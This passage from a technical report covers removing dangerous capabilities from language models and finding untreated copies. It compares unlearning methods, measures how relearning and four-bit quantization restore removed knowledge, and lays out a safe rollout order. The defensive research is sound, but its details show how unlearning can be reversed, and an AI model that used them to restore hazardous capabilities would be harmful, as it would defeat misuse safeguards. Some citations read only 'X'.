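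When a file has the right structure but an unknown hash, engineers can compare the weights themselves. The modelDNA tool samples weights at the same positions in two models and measures how similar they are. Bin Adil and Aamir tried it on a four-bit copy of Mistral-7B. After reading 149 MB of the 4.4 GB file, the tool gave a similarity of 0.998 with the 16-bit original and 0.003 with an unrelated model of the same shape. In a wider test, it identified the correct parent for all 13 models scored. This test was small and was run by the tool's own developers, and the tool found no match for a model whose makers had added layers.

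Thakur and Khoury (2026), in *Training Leaves Traces*, also used weights alone to distinguish fine-tuned, pruned and quantized versions of a model from unrelated models. In small tests, their method correctly identified three public models as related to LLaMA-2 and seven as unrelated.

These comparisons can show that a file belongs to the model's family, but they are less suited to showing whether it predates the unlearning. They must allow for small changes to the weights, and unlearning often makes only small changes. In the modelDNA tests, one fine-tuned model was so similar to its parent (0.9998) that the tool misclassified it as a quantized copy. Engineers still have to test a matching file for the capability.

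It also helps to know which of two related models came first. Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues (2026), in *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference*, estimated this without looking at the weights, by measuring the probability each model assigned to a set of fine-tuning examples. A model trained on those examples assigns them a higher probability, and models made from it tend to inherit the effect. Across 25 family trees, the method picked the correct parent 74% of the time when the researchers had the actual training examples, compared with about 17% by chance in most of the trees. But it leaves out merged models and assumes that no model in the family is missing, which people searching for lost copies cannot assume.

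Comparing weights cannot link a distilled model to the original, though comparing their outputs may provide some evidence. A company that wants a dependable list of distilled models has to record who trains on its model's outputs.

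## Choosing a removal method

A company that has found its untreated copies needs a treated version to replace them. Removal methods differ in how much of the capability they leave in that version. Someone with the weights may bring the capability back through further training, which is called relearning. The methods also differ in which older files they need, and a company cannot delete a checkpoint that its next removal depends on. Some methods also create new files that have the capability.

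### How RMU works

Many methods edit the finished model. The most common baseline among them is representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), which changes the model's activations, the lists of numbers that each layer computes for every token and passes to the next layer. Engineers choose a layer and collect two sets of text, one on the dangerous subject and one on harmless subjects. They then train the model briefly so that dangerous text produces activations pointing in a random direction, and the later layers receive nothing useful. Harmless text should produce the same activations as before.

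Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, describe this as the sum of two losses, numbers that training tries to make small:

loss = average of ‖h(t) − c·u‖² over dangerous text + α × average of ‖h(t) − h₀(t)‖² over harmless text

Here h(t) is the activation for token t in the model the engineers are changing, and h₀(t) is the original model's activation for the same token. The random direction is u, and c sets how far the activations should move along it. A larger α preserves more of the model's general ability but weakens the unlearning.

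RMU needs no earlier checkpoint, but it computes h₀(t) from the original model, so the machine that runs the unlearning usually holds an untreated copy. Engineers should add that copy to the inventory.

### Why relearning reverses it

RMU lowers test scores sharply, but a low score can mean either that the knowledge is gone or that the model has stopped showing it. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, devised a test to distinguish the two. They made a model unlearn a set of unrelated facts, such as the years of historical events, then retrained it on four-fifths of them and tested it on the rest. Knowing the year of one event is almost no help in working out the year of another, so a high score on the remaining facts must come from knowledge still in the weights.

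One study tested RMU and two other methods on Llama 3 8B, using 628 facts for retraining and 157 for testing. For knowledge from pretraining, the main stage of training on large amounts of text, the unlearned models regained at least 88% of the accuracy that the original model reached after the same retraining. Even when RMU was so strong that accuracy on material the model should have kept fell to 25%, accuracy on the supposedly forgotten dates was still high after retraining.

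Deeb and Roger later corrected part of their results. One of their four datasets contained invented people's birthdays, which they had taught the model by fine-tuning. The first version accidentally listed some names twice with different birthdays, and in that version, retraining recovered the unlearned facts. When they repeated the experiment with unique names, the recovery rate stayed high for RMU but fell below 35% for the other two methods. A model that had never seen the birthdays reached 31.2% accuracy, so those two methods may have removed nearly everything. This suggests that facts added late by fine-tuning are easier to remove than knowledge from pretraining. A benchmark of invented facts can therefore make a method look more effective than it is.

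Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, offer an explanation of why relearning works so quickly. Activations vary much more in some directions than in others. In Llama-3.1-8B, unlearning mostly moved them along the few directions in which they vary most, and retraining often reversed over 90% of the movement in those directions. Their approximate formula for the share that retraining reverses in direction k is:

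share reversed ≈ 1 − exp(−a · σₖ² · T)

Here, σₖ² is the variance in that direction, T is the number of retraining steps, and a is a constant. If a · σₖ² · T is 3 for a high-variance direction, retraining reverses about 95% of the change. In a direction with a hundredth of the variance, the same retraining reverses about 3%. The formula assumes a simplified, linear model of training, but it fits the measured pattern.

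They therefore designed minor component unlearning (MCU), which targets low-variance directions. They combined it with an earlier technique, CIR, which removes the high-variance part of each weight update. The table gives some of their results on cybersecurity questions from WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge on which guessing scores about 25%. MMLU tests general knowledge. "MLP Breaking" is an alternative to RMU that pushes the outputs of certain layers away from their original values.

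| Method | MMLU | WMDP-Cyber after unlearning | WMDP-Cyber after relearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 65.1% | 57.6% (no unlearning) | – |
| RMU | 52.8% | 28.7% | 54.6% |
| RMU + CIR | 64.1% | 28.0% | 50.5% |
| RMU + CIR + MCU | 64.7% | 31.7% | 43.3% |
| MLP Breaking + CIR | 65.0% | 20.2% | 37.2% |
| MLP Breaking + CIR + MCU | 64.7% | 25.9% | 31.6% |

After plain RMU, relearning restored nearly the whole score. The best combination stayed within seven points of random guessing after relearning and removed almost no general knowledge, a real improvement on the methods of 2024. But adding only MCU to RMU helped little. The score after relearning was still 53.9%, so the explanation based on variance is probably incomplete. Xiao and colleagues also chose the attack themselves, and a method that resists one kind of retraining may not resist another.

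These tests measure knowledge of facts. Deeb and Roger point out that their test does not suit a skill such as coding, because practice on some tasks also teaches the others. A company whose model can write attack code would need to compare how the model relearns that skill after unlearning with how a similar model that never had the skill learns it. The company should also test any compressed version separately, since quantization can undo some unlearning.

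### Filtering and suppression during pretraining

Data filtering removes text about the dangerous subject before training begins. If the filter works, every checkpoint from that run lacks the capability, so the run leaves no untreated copies. But the company has to train a new model, and the old model and everything made from it still need separate treatment. Filters also miss some documents about the subject and discard some useful ones.

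Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, tested whether a developer can improve on filtering by also training the model against the removed text. They trained models of 113 million to 1.03 billion parameters on educational web pages, with medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject. They used a classifier to rank the pages by medical content and removed the most medical fifth of the text. During pretraining, they took one step of gradient ascent on the most medical of the removed pages for every 50 ordinary steps. Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training, so it makes the model worse at predicting the chosen text.

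They then fine-tuned each model on PubMed, a collection of medical papers, until it predicted unseen PubMed text as well as a model trained without filtering. The table gives the results for the largest models. The middle column shows how much worse each model was before fine-tuning than the unfiltered model at predicting correct answers to medical questions.

| Method | Increase in loss on medical questions | PubMed tokens needed to match the unfiltered model |
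|---|---|---|
| Filtering whole documents | 1.27 | 0.10 million |
| Filtering whole documents, then RMU | 4.69 | 0.15 million |
| Filtering individual medical tokens | 3.04 | 0.23 million |
| Filtering whole documents, with suppression during pretraining | 4.09 | 2.09 million |

Before the attack, the RMU model looked worse at medicine than the suppressed model, so an ordinary test would have favoured RMU. But the RMU model needed only about a fourteenth as much fine-tuning to recover as the suppressed model did. In another experiment, where ordinary training and suppression shared the optimizer's running averages, suppression seemed far stronger at first, but nearly all of the extra medical loss disappeared within the first few steps of fine-tuning.

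Suppression's advantage grew with model size. It withstood about three times as much fine-tuning as filtering alone at 113 million parameters, and about twenty times as much at 1.03 billion. It did little harm to general text prediction but more to performance on questions about biology, the subject closest to medicine.

Every model still recovered, and 2.09 million tokens is only 0.010% of what the largest model saw in pretraining. Anyone with the weights and suitable text could fine-tune on that many tokens quickly. Glarou and Jaggi pretrained each model with one random seed, did not try every kind of attack and did not test any genuinely hazardous subject. Their largest model is hundreds of times smaller than many commercial ones, so this experiment doesn't show whether the trend continues at larger scales.

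The measure may also exaggerate how easily medical knowledge returns, because some of the early improvement could come from learning how medical papers are written. On the medical questions, the suppressed model remained behind the filtered one even at the end of a longer attack, but by then it was no better protected than the model with token filtering.

The timing of suppression affects which checkpoints a company can keep. In the models with 521 million parameters, recovering the capability took 13.5 times as much fine-tuning as with filtering alone when suppression began at the start of training. Starting 60% of the way through raised this to 16 times, but did more harm to the models' ability in biology. A late start also leaves earlier checkpoints protected only by filtering, so they may be less resistant than the final model.

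### Unlearning followed by distillation

Developers can use distillation on an existing model without filtering all its training data. To study why editing a model works so badly, Lee and colleagues trained a small language model on equal amounts of English and Korean, with Korean as the capability to remove. They trained a second model on English alone, then trained the bilingual model to copy the second model's outputs until the two behaved almost identically. When they fine-tuned both on Korean, the formerly bilingual model learned it much faster, because its weights retained some Korean capability that its outputs hadn't revealed.

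By contrast, when Lee and colleagues trained a model with random weights to copy the same English-only model, it learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model did. The new model had never contained Korean, and the outputs it copied did not teach it any.

A developer who needs to remove a capability usually has no equivalent of the English-only model to copy. Lee and colleagues therefore used an ordinary unlearning method to make a teacher and distilled that teacher into fresh weights. The new model was much harder to retrain than the teacher, and this held for RMU and two other methods. The quality of the teacher still mattered. In an experiment on removing multiplication and division, RMU left 62% accuracy on addition and subtraction and 6.8% on the unwanted operations. An alternative method left 80% and 1.3%, respectively, and made a better teacher.

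Because training from fresh weights is expensive, they also tried damaging the teacher's weights and then repairing them by distillation:

θ_start = (1 − α) · θ_teacher + α · β · N

N is random noise, β sets its size, and α sets how much of the teacher to replace (this α is unrelated to the one in RMU's formula). With α at 0, the student starts as a copy of the teacher, and with α and β both at 1, it starts from scratch. Higher values of α made relearning harder but took more computing. At the strongest setting, the student resisted relearning as well as a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, using 60–80% of the computing that retraining needed and labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data.

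Those results come from small models that Lee and colleagues trained themselves. On Gemma-2-2B, an existing Google model with about 2 billion parameters, the method made relearning harder but lowered the MMLU score by 4.88% on average. Some other methods achieved a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues suspect they distilled too little, since they used an amount of text equal to only 0.015% of the original pretraining data.

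The inventory should count the teacher as an untreated copy. It behaves as intended in tests, but it dates from before the step that made the removal resistant to relearning, so relearning restores its capability quickly. The original model from which engineers made the teacher needs the same attention, as do the damaged starting weights. In the Gemma experiment, α was 0.25 and β was 0, so every starting weight was 0.75 times the teacher's, and anyone with that file could calculate the teacher's weights exactly. Once the company has tested the distilled model, it should delete or lock away all three files, along with any checkpoints from early in the distillation.

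### Methods that use earlier states

Some methods for removing data use states the developer saved during training. They aim to produce the model that would have resulted from training without the chosen data, either exactly (exact unlearning) or approximately.

Sharded training, or SISA, divides the training data in advance to make later deletion easier. The developer splits the data into shards, trains a model on each and combines the models' answers. The developer also divides each shard into slices and saves the model after training on each slice. X credits the method to Bourtoule and colleagues (2021) and explains that only the parts affected by a deletion need retraining.

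Suppose a company uses SISA with 20 shards of 10 slices each, which gives 200 saved states, and someone asks it to delete a record in slice 7 of shard 3. Engineers return to the state of shard 3 saved after slice 6 and retrain on slices 7 to 10 without the record. The company can keep the states saved after slices 1 to 6, because they were saved before training reached the record, but it should delete the four old states saved after slices 7 to 10. The other 19 shards stay as they are. SISA suits a single large language model poorly, because it trains each model on only a fraction of the data.

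Model State Arithmetic, the method in *Revisiting the Past*, works on an ordinary training run. Engineers take a checkpoint from before the model saw the unwanted documents, with weights θ₀, and fine-tune it on those documents to get θ₁. The difference estimates what the documents did to the weights, and engineers subtract it from the final model, θ_D:

θ_f = θ₁ − θ₀

θ_unlearn = θ_D − α · θ_f + β · θ_r

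The optional term θ_r is a similar difference calculated from documents the model should remember. The settings α and β control the size of each change. If one weight rises from 0.50 to 0.54 during fine-tuning, its difference is 0.04. With α at 1 and no θ_r, that weight's final value of 0.61 becomes 0.57.

In an experiment in *Revisiting the Past*, training Llama-3.1-8B on documents with false information about real people and other well-known entities lowered its accuracy on questions about those entities from 64.80% to 44.31%. Model State Arithmetic raised it to 63.95%, while the best of the other methods reached 49.19%. Going back to a checkpoint from before the training would lose everything useful that the model learned afterwards.

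How well the method works depends on the age of the checkpoint. In one experiment, OLMo-2-7B was trained on about 4 trillion tokens before it was trained on text about invented authors. A checkpoint from 3.86 trillion tokens preserved 83% of the answers about authors the model was meant to remember, but one from 0.5 trillion preserved only 64%. A checkpoint from after training on the unwanted text also worked less well. In a test on a smaller Llama model, a statistical comparison easily distinguished the resulting model from one never trained on that text, but could not do so when the method started from an earlier checkpoint.

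These benchmarks measure what a model answers or recites, and they cover documents rather than a skill, so good results don't show how well the treated version would resist retraining. The method also creates new files that need protection. The fine-tuned checkpoint θ₁ has been trained on the documents that the company wants to remove, and anyone who has the treated version and the differences can add the differences back to get θ_D.

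Exact replay goes further by repeating a recorded training run from a clean checkpoint without the chosen examples. X showed that replay can reproduce every number in the model that training without those examples would have produced. In one test, a replay without 5% of the examples matched all of the roughly 2.8 billion numbers in a Pythia model trained without them, along with the optimizer's state. Each test used a single graphics processor. The guarantee applies only if the developer set up the record before training started, and replay also needs the complete checkpoint, including the optimizer state.

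Even an exact replay can leave behaviour almost unchanged. When X removed 400 examples about invented authors from a Llama fine-tuning run, the original and replayed models scored nearly the same on those examples. The run used a very low learning rate and may never have taught the model the facts, so the result does not show that replay fails to remove knowledge. But because of cases like this, a company has to test for the capability as well as check that the calculation was exact. X also acknowledges that replay does not erase backups, caches or other checkpoints.

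### Which checkpoints these methods need

Model State Arithmetic, SISA and replay all start from a state saved before the model was trained on the unwanted data. A state saved later is more likely to have the capability and is less useful for removing it. A company can therefore keep the earlier checkpoints for removal and delete the later ones, although it may have policy reasons to keep a capable version.

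In the earlier example of a company with 12 training checkpoints, the first four lacked the capability. If the relevant documents entered training after the fourth checkpoint, engineers could keep that checkpoint as a starting point for future removals and delete the eight later ones. A capability test measures how dangerous a checkpoint is, but engineers need training records to confirm that it is clean enough to start from, because a model can be trained on some of the documents before the capability shows up in a test.

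This helps little when the relevant data appears throughout training. X gives a formula for the average position of the first unwanted example when m of them lie at random among T training examples:

average first position = (T + 1) ÷ (m + 1)

With 999 unwanted documents among a million, the first appears at about position 1,000. A clean checkpoint would have to come from the first 0.1% of training, when the model has learned very little. Replay from there repeats almost the whole run:

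| Unwanted examples at random positions | Average share of the run to repeat |
|---|---|
| 1 | About 50% |
| 20 | 95.2% |
| 203 | 99.5% |
| 1,013 | 99.9% |

These figures assume a perfectly placed checkpoint. When X removed a random 5% of the examples from the Pythia run, replay took 3,136 seconds, compared with 3,183 for the original training. SISA has the same problem. If 100 unwanted records are spread at random across 20 shards, each shard has only about a 0.6% chance of containing none of them. Model State Arithmetic can still run from a very early checkpoint, but its estimate gets worse.

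A dangerous capability usually draws on this kind of scattered data. A model that can attack industrial controllers has learned from programming tutorials, network manuals and security reports throughout pretraining. Checkpoints are most useful when the capability comes from a distinct late stage, such as fine-tuning on security documents. The company probably has a suitable checkpoint then, because it would normally have saved the model just before that stage.

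### Capabilities in removable parts

Developers can also arrange training so that a capability collects in a part of the model that they can later delete. Selective gradient masking reserves some of the weights for a chosen subject. Whenever the model trains on text about that subject, the updates to all other weights are set to zero, so only the reserved weights change. Developers delete those weights after training.

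In July 2026, Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* described a development of this idea. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, worked with the software company AE Studio on the method, called Gradient-Routed Auxiliary Modules (GRAM). For each sensitive subject, GRAM adds a small group of neurons to every layer, and together these neurons form that subject's module. When the model trains on virology text, it can use its general knowledge to predict the text, but most or all of the learning happens in the virology module.

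Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, who developed GRAM, sometimes freeze the general weights completely during training on a sensitive subject and sometimes let them learn a little. The more they freeze these weights, the better the subject stays separated from the rest of the model.

The main test used models with 800 million parameters and four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and specialist code. The models trained on 16 billion tokens of general text and about 40 million on each subject. Deleting a subject's module removed the model's knowledge of that subject nearly as well as never training on it, and the removal withstood fine-tuning about as well as data filtering did. An ordinary unlearning method failed the same test. Since each of the four modules can be present or absent, one training run gives 2⁴ = 16 versions of the model, whereas filtering would need 16 runs.

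GRAM also did better than filtering when half the training data had no labels. Filtering treats an unlabelled virology paper as general text, so the whole model learns from it. Roland and colleagues left all the modules active for unlabelled text, and most of what the model learned about a sensitive subject still went into the matching module. Few developers have complete labels, so the ability to work with partial labels may be GRAM's most useful property.

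GRAM performed about as well as filtering at seven model sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. Anthropic calls the results preliminary and has not used the method in any production model. The experiments measured how well models predict text, not whether they can carry out dangerous tasks. Some capabilities may be too closely mixed with general knowledge for any module to contain them.

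GRAM's main purpose is to control access, so its developers expect someone to keep the modules. If a company deletes the virology module from its public service, the module is still in the master copy and in any version the company runs for approved laboratories. It will also still be on the public servers' disks if they receive the complete file and the software drops the module only as the model loads. To prevent this, the company should delete the module from the file before sending it to the servers.

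Removing the capability everywhere means deleting the module from the master copy, the training checkpoints and the backups. The module is in the same place in each of these, so in principle engineers could delete it from an old checkpoint without further training. Roland and colleagues did not report trying this, but it would be a considerable advantage over methods that have to start from scratch on each checkpoint.

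They also compared GRAM with a simpler method, which trains a model on filtered data and then adds a separate LoRA adapter for each sensitive subject. A single adapter worked about as well as a GRAM module, but combining several made the model worse. Each adapter contains a capability that the base file lacks, whereas the adapters described earlier contain the unlearning. Deleting every copy of an adapter would therefore remove the capability completely, unless someone had merged the adapter into a full-size model.

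### Comparing the methods

A company whose model can already write attack code cannot use filtering, suppression or modules without training a new model. For the existing model, it could start with an editing method that has held up in relearning tests, and treat the result as temporary while the weights remain under its control. If it already plans to distil a smaller model for its customers, unlearning the teacher first adds little work. Model State Arithmetic or replay is worth considering only if training records show that the model saw the relevant data late in training.

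| Method | What stays in the treated version | Older files it needs | Files that still have the capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | Most of the knowledge, which relearning restores quickly | The original model, during treatment | The original and all earlier copies that have it |
| Editing with CIR and MCU | Less than RMU in tests on one 8-billion-parameter model | The original model, during treatment | The same as for RMU |
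| Data filtering and retraining | Whatever the model learns from documents the filter missed or from related subjects | None | The previous model and its copies |
| Filtering with suppression | Harder to restore than with filtering alone, up to 1.03 billion parameters | None, but it needs some of the removed text | The previous model and its copies |
| Unlearning, then distillation | Little in small models, with weaker evidence for larger ones | The original and the teacher, until distillation ends | The original, the teacher and the damaged starting weights |
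| SISA | None of the deleted records' influence, though other data may support the capability | States saved before each record | Old states saved after the record |
| Model State Arithmetic | An uncertain amount, since its main tests did not involve retraining | A checkpoint from before the data | The old final model, later checkpoints and the fine-tuned checkpoint |
| Exact replay | None of the deleted examples' influence, though other data may support the capability | A complete clean checkpoint and a record of the run | The old final model and later checkpoints |
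| Gradient masking or GRAM | About as much as after data filtering, up to 5 billion parameters for GRAM | None | The master copy and every file that still includes the module |

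## Replacing replicas, cached weights and compressed versions

Once a company has tested a treated version, it has to get that version into a service that is already answering requests. Machines keep failing, restarting and joining the service while engineers make the change, and each one loads whatever weights it finds. The work is safest in this order:

1. Publish the treated version in the model registry under a new name, with its content hash.
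2. Stop new machines from loading the old version. Engineers point the deployment settings and container images at the treated version, and set the loading software to refuse any weights file without an approved hash.
3. Replace the running replicas in batches.
4. Clear the cached weights on each machine as soon as its replica has changed over, along with its prompt and answer caches.
5. Update the standby regions.
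6. Rebuild every model derived from the old version.

If engineers blocked the old version before publishing the new one, a replica that failed in between would have nothing to load. If they replaced replicas before blocking the old version, a machine that restarted could load the old version again. Services that let a new replica copy its weights from a running one need an extra rule at step 2 that allows copying only from replicas with the approved hash.

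Some services automatically move traffic to a standby region when the main one fails. For these services, engineers should update the standby region alongside the first batch of replicas, because a failure of the main region during the rollout would otherwise send every customer to the old version.

### Gradual rollout or immediate cutover

The hypothetical company with 60 serving groups could replace 5 groups every 20 minutes, which takes 12 batches, or 4 hours. Suppose each group serves the old version until its swap at the end of a 20-minute interval. Then 60 groups serve the old version in the first interval, 55 in the second and 5 in the last:

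(60 + 55 + … + 5) ÷ 12 = 32.5 groups on average

32.5 ÷ 60 ≈ 54%

If requests spread evenly, about 54% of those in the four hours reach the old version. That is as many as it would receive in 130 minutes of full traffic. For n batches of t minutes each, the general formula is:

exposure in minutes of full traffic = t × (n + 1) ÷ 2

| Plan | Time to finish | Groups out of service at each swap | Exposure in minutes of full traffic |
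|---|---|---|---|
| 5 groups every 20 minutes | 4 hours | 5 | 130 |
| 15 groups every 20 minutes | 80 minutes | 15 | 50 |
| Prepare 60 extra groups for 20 minutes, then switch all traffic | 20 minutes | None | 20 |
| Stop all 60 groups, then reload them | As long as loading takes | 60 | 0 |

With an immediate cutover, the untreated version answers far fewer requests, but the switch requires either spare hardware or an outage. Preparing a second set of groups temporarily doubles the hardware needed, and few companies have 60 spare groups. Stopping all the groups to reload them leaves customers without service. The 60 groups then request 48 TB from storage at once, so loading may take much longer than it does for one group. Engineers can shorten the outage by copying the treated version to local disks beforehand, if the disks have room for two 800 GB models.

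A gradual rollout also limits the harm to customers if the treated version is faulty. Unlearning can damage a model's general ability, and problems that the tests missed may appear only with real requests. With the slowest plan, engineers can stop after the first batch, when a twelfth of customers' requests are affected.

A determined user can reach the old version during a rollout more easily than the average suggests. Halfway through, each request has a 50% chance of reaching it, so someone who sends the same request ten times has a 99.9% chance of getting at least one answer from the old model. Even when only 5 of the 60 groups still run the old model, that chance is 58%. For a dangerous capability, a company might therefore test one batch briefly and then replace the rest as fast as its spare capacity allows. It could also use a filter to block requests on the subject until the last group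 has changed over. A four-hour rollout is much easier to justify if the aim is to remove one person's data.

### How old images and standby regions bring the old version back

Suppose the company finishes its rollout at 1 p.m. Demand rises at 3 p.m., and the scaling software starts six more groups from a container image that an engineer built last month with the old weights inside. Six of the 66 groups now serve the old version, so about 9% of requests reach it. If the company's dashboard takes the version label from the deployment settings, it will list all 66 groups as treated.

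The standby region can cause a bigger failure. Suppose it copies the registry every night at 2 a.m., and a fault at 6 p.m. moves all traffic there. Every request then reaches the old version, and the next copy is eight hours away. When the main region recovers, it may synchronize its files from the standby region, which could overwrite the treated version in the registry as well. Both failures can happen without an attacker or a deliberate rollback.

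Four kinds of monitoring can reveal these failures:

- Each replica reports the hash of the file it loaded, and an alarm sounds if an unapproved hash appears. The software has to calculate this hash from the weights themselves, wherever they came from.
- A test program regularly sends each group a question that the old version answers and the treated version does not. It contacts groups directly, because a request through the ordinary entrance reaches only one of them.
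- Storage logs record every attempt to read the old files, including failed ones, which show which machines still have the wrong settings.
- A separate check compares the registry in each standby region with the main one. Customer traffic reveals nothing about a standby region until it takes over.

The test question should be about something harmless that the treated version also lost, to keep dangerous answers out of the monitoring logs. The test can miss an old model that happens to answer badly, so the company also needs the hashes.

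### Why rounding can undo unlearning

The company's four-bit version was made before the removal, so engineers have to make it again from the treated version. They also have to test the result, because quantization can reverse unlearning that worked at full precision.

Quantization rounds each weight w to the nearest multiple of a step Δ:

Q(w) = Δ × round(w ÷ Δ)

Engineers usually set the step separately for each group of weights. In a common scheme, it is the largest absolute value in the group divided by 8 for four-bit storage, or by 128 for eight-bit storage. If the largest weight is 0.8, the steps are 0.1 and 0.00625. Suppose unlearning moves one weight from 0.532 to 0.541:

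| Storage | Step | Original weight becomes | Treated weight becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 bits | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 8 bits | 0.00625 | 0.53125 | 0.54375 |

The two weights stay distinct at eight bits, but at four bits they become identical and the change made by unlearning disappears. If this happens to nearly every weight, the four-bit version of the treated model is almost the same file as the four-bit version of the original.

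A change smaller than the step can survive if the weight lies near a rounding boundary. For weights spread evenly between boundaries, the chance is roughly the size of the change divided by the step, or 9% for the change of 0.009 above.

Real unlearning changes are often far smaller. In *QUAIL*, Mishra and Mehreen (2026) measured a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters before and after unlearning. The average weight moved by 0.0000297, and 83% of weights did not move. When four-bit rounding used a single step of 0.268 for the whole model, practically 100% of weights rounded to the same value as before. With a separate step for each table of weights, 99.94% did.

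### What researchers found in 2024

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, brought the problem to wide attention. They took models trained on BBC news articles or the Harry Potter books, applied six unlearning methods and then rounded the weights. With the four methods that included a term to preserve other knowledge, the models kept an average of 21% of the unwanted knowledge at full precision and 83% after four-bit quantization. Eight-bit models behaved much like the full-precision ones.

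The table shows how closely some of the models' continuations of passages from the books matched the original text, on a scale from 0 to 100. Gradient ascent and negative preference optimization (NPO) both make the unwanted text less likely. The versions shown here also penalize the model for changing its answers on other text.

| Model | Full precision | 8 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.8 | 99.0 | 85.3 |
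| Retrained without the books | 14.3 | – | 13.6 |
| Gradient ascent | 13.0 | 12.4 | 75.6 |
| NPO | 12.4 | 11.7 | 70.9 |

The retrained model is a control. Its score stayed low at four bits, so rounding reveals knowledge of the books that the unlearned models still had rather than creating it.

GPTQ and AWQ, which are more elaborate four-bit methods, did no better than simple rounding. Both use sample text to reduce rounding errors, but that text is general and unrelated to the unlearning.

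Zhang and colleagues attributed the recovery to the small weight changes that unlearning makes. Benchmarks typically run unlearning with a learning rate (the setting for how far each training step moves the weights) of 0.00001 or less, whereas Llama 3 8B trained at up to 0.0003. Small changes protect the model's other abilities, but rounding removes them. Four-bit models therefore often regained useful knowledge along with unwanted knowledge. On the news articles, the gradient ascent model's score for knowledge it was meant to keep rose from 23.1 to 45.8 after rounding. If a company's unlearned model improves when compressed, the compression may have reversed the unlearning.

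### Explanations and remedies since then

The rounding explanation is incomplete. Even at eight bits, about 99% of the weights that Mishra and Mehreen measured rounded to the same value as before unlearning, yet eight-bit models in the 2024 experiments mostly kept their unlearning. The two teams rounded differently, so their results are only loosely comparable, but they suggest that a small share of weights can account for much of the unlearning.

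Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction*, looked at how quickly unlearning fails when anything disturbs the weights. If rounding changes the weights by ΔW, the unlearning loss changes approximately as follows:

L(W + ΔW) ≈ L(W) + g · ΔW + ½ ΔWᵀ H ΔW

Here g is the slope of the loss and H its curvature. They found that unlearning tends to settle in a narrow valley with steep sides, where a small disturbance is enough to bring the unwanted text back. The loss on text the model should keep is much flatter, so rounding does less harm there. The slope and curvature terms also help explain the difference between four and eight bits. If the rounding error is 16 times smaller at eight bits, the slope term shrinks by a factor of 16 and the curvature term by a factor of 256.

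Wang and colleagues report that knowledge of the news articles rose from about 13% of the original model's level to 54% after compression to four bits. That is lower than the 83% from 2024, but the two figures have different baselines. The 2024 percentages appear to compare each four-bit model with the four-bit original, which has lost some knowledge, while the 54% is consistent with a comparison to the full-precision original.

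One group of remedies makes larger changes in fewer places. SURE, the 2024 team's remedy, raised the learning rate and updated only the parts of the model most relevant to the unwanted text. It cut the four-bit score for gradient ascent on the books from 75.6 to 16.4, but the score for knowledge the model was meant to keep fell from 51.3 to 35.5. The results also depended heavily on the settings. *Forgetting Only What Matters* (2026) concentrates its changes in selected layers, and in a 1-billion-parameter Llama model this moved more of the weights across a four-bit boundary than methods that changed every layer. Concentration does not always help, however. A very localized method described in *TULIP* (2026) held up best of those compared at eight bits but weakened at four, perhaps because it changed too little of the model.

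Abitante, Pasquali and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation*, did the unlearning in a LoRA adapter, which tolerates a higher learning rate, and merged the adapter into the model before rounding the weights to four bits. In their best result, the model could reproduce almost nothing from the Harry Potter books at full or four-bit precision, and at four bits it did about as well on related knowledge as the original model did at four bits. The same method barely removed the news articles, even at full precision. The models they unlearned without an adapter also recalled little or no more after rounding than before it, so the experiment hardly reproduced the failure that the adapter was supposed to prevent.

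Other remedies simulate rounding during unlearning. Wang and colleagues rounded the most sensitive weights during training, about 0.1% of the total in their preferred setting, and updated only the layers that mattered most for the unwanted text. For gradient ascent on the news articles, the four-bit score for unwanted knowledge fell from 50.9 to 33.0, slightly below the 36.0 of a four-bit model retrained without the articles. The score for knowledge the model should keep also fell, from 45.8 to 38.9. The method worked slightly less well with AWQ and GPTQ. These results are the most convincing of the group because they come close to those of a model never trained on the text, but they cover only gradient ascent, NPO and similar methods on models of up to 8 billion parameters.

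*QUAIL* presents a method that is meant to keep the treated model's outputs at least a minimum distance from the original's. Mishra and Mehreen say this preserves unlearning when the model is compressed to four bits, but their results on news articles show no clear gain. At four bits, ordinary gradient ascent scored 24.4 for reproducing the articles, and the versions with the added distance scored between 24.2 and 37.0.

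Khan and Sohel (2026), in *DurableUn*, studied a model stored in four bits with a separate 16-bit adapter that does the unlearning. When they simulated rounding the adapter to four bits, accuracy on the unwanted questions rose from 2.8% to 26.2%. When they merged the adapter into the model before rounding everything with a standard four-bit tool, accuracy did not recover. A company that distributes its unlearning as an adapter should therefore merge it before compressing, or at least keep the adapter at 16 bits.

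Two other claims in *DurableUn* need caution. Khan and Sohel call eight-bit rounding harmless because every model scored zero after it on questions the models should no longer answer. But unlearning had failed on some of those models, which scored near 60% before rounding, so the simulated rounding probably broke the models or the test. Their remedy passed at every precision, but it also cut accuracy to 4.5% on questions the model should still answer, which makes the model useless.

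Engineers can also compress the model first and unlearn afterwards, so no later rounding can erase the change. *Hallucination-Guided Unlearning* (2026) compares the two orders and finds treatment after compression slightly better. It is also one of the few sources here with results for hazardous knowledge. On WMDP's questions about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, a model treated at 16 bits scored 24.4%, about the same as guessing. Models treated after compression scored 25.1% at eight bits and 26.3% at four, with almost no loss of general knowledge. Treating each compressed version separately takes more work and creates more treated versions to test.

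### Testing the compressed version

Testing the full-precision model can't replace testing the compressed one. Testing only the compressed model isn't enough either, because compression can lower a test score without removing anything. *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (2026) reports that when 150 unlearned models were retested at four bits, many scored lower on how well they could reproduce the unwanted text.

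Testers should compare the compressed treated version with the compressed original, because compression alone can lower the score. Four-bit rounding cut the original model's score for continuing the news articles from 58.4 to 34.2. If a compressed treated version scores 34, unlearning appears effective when compared with the full-precision original, but rounding alone explains nearly all of the drop. Testers need an untreated compressed copy for this comparison, and it should stay in the inventory until they finish.

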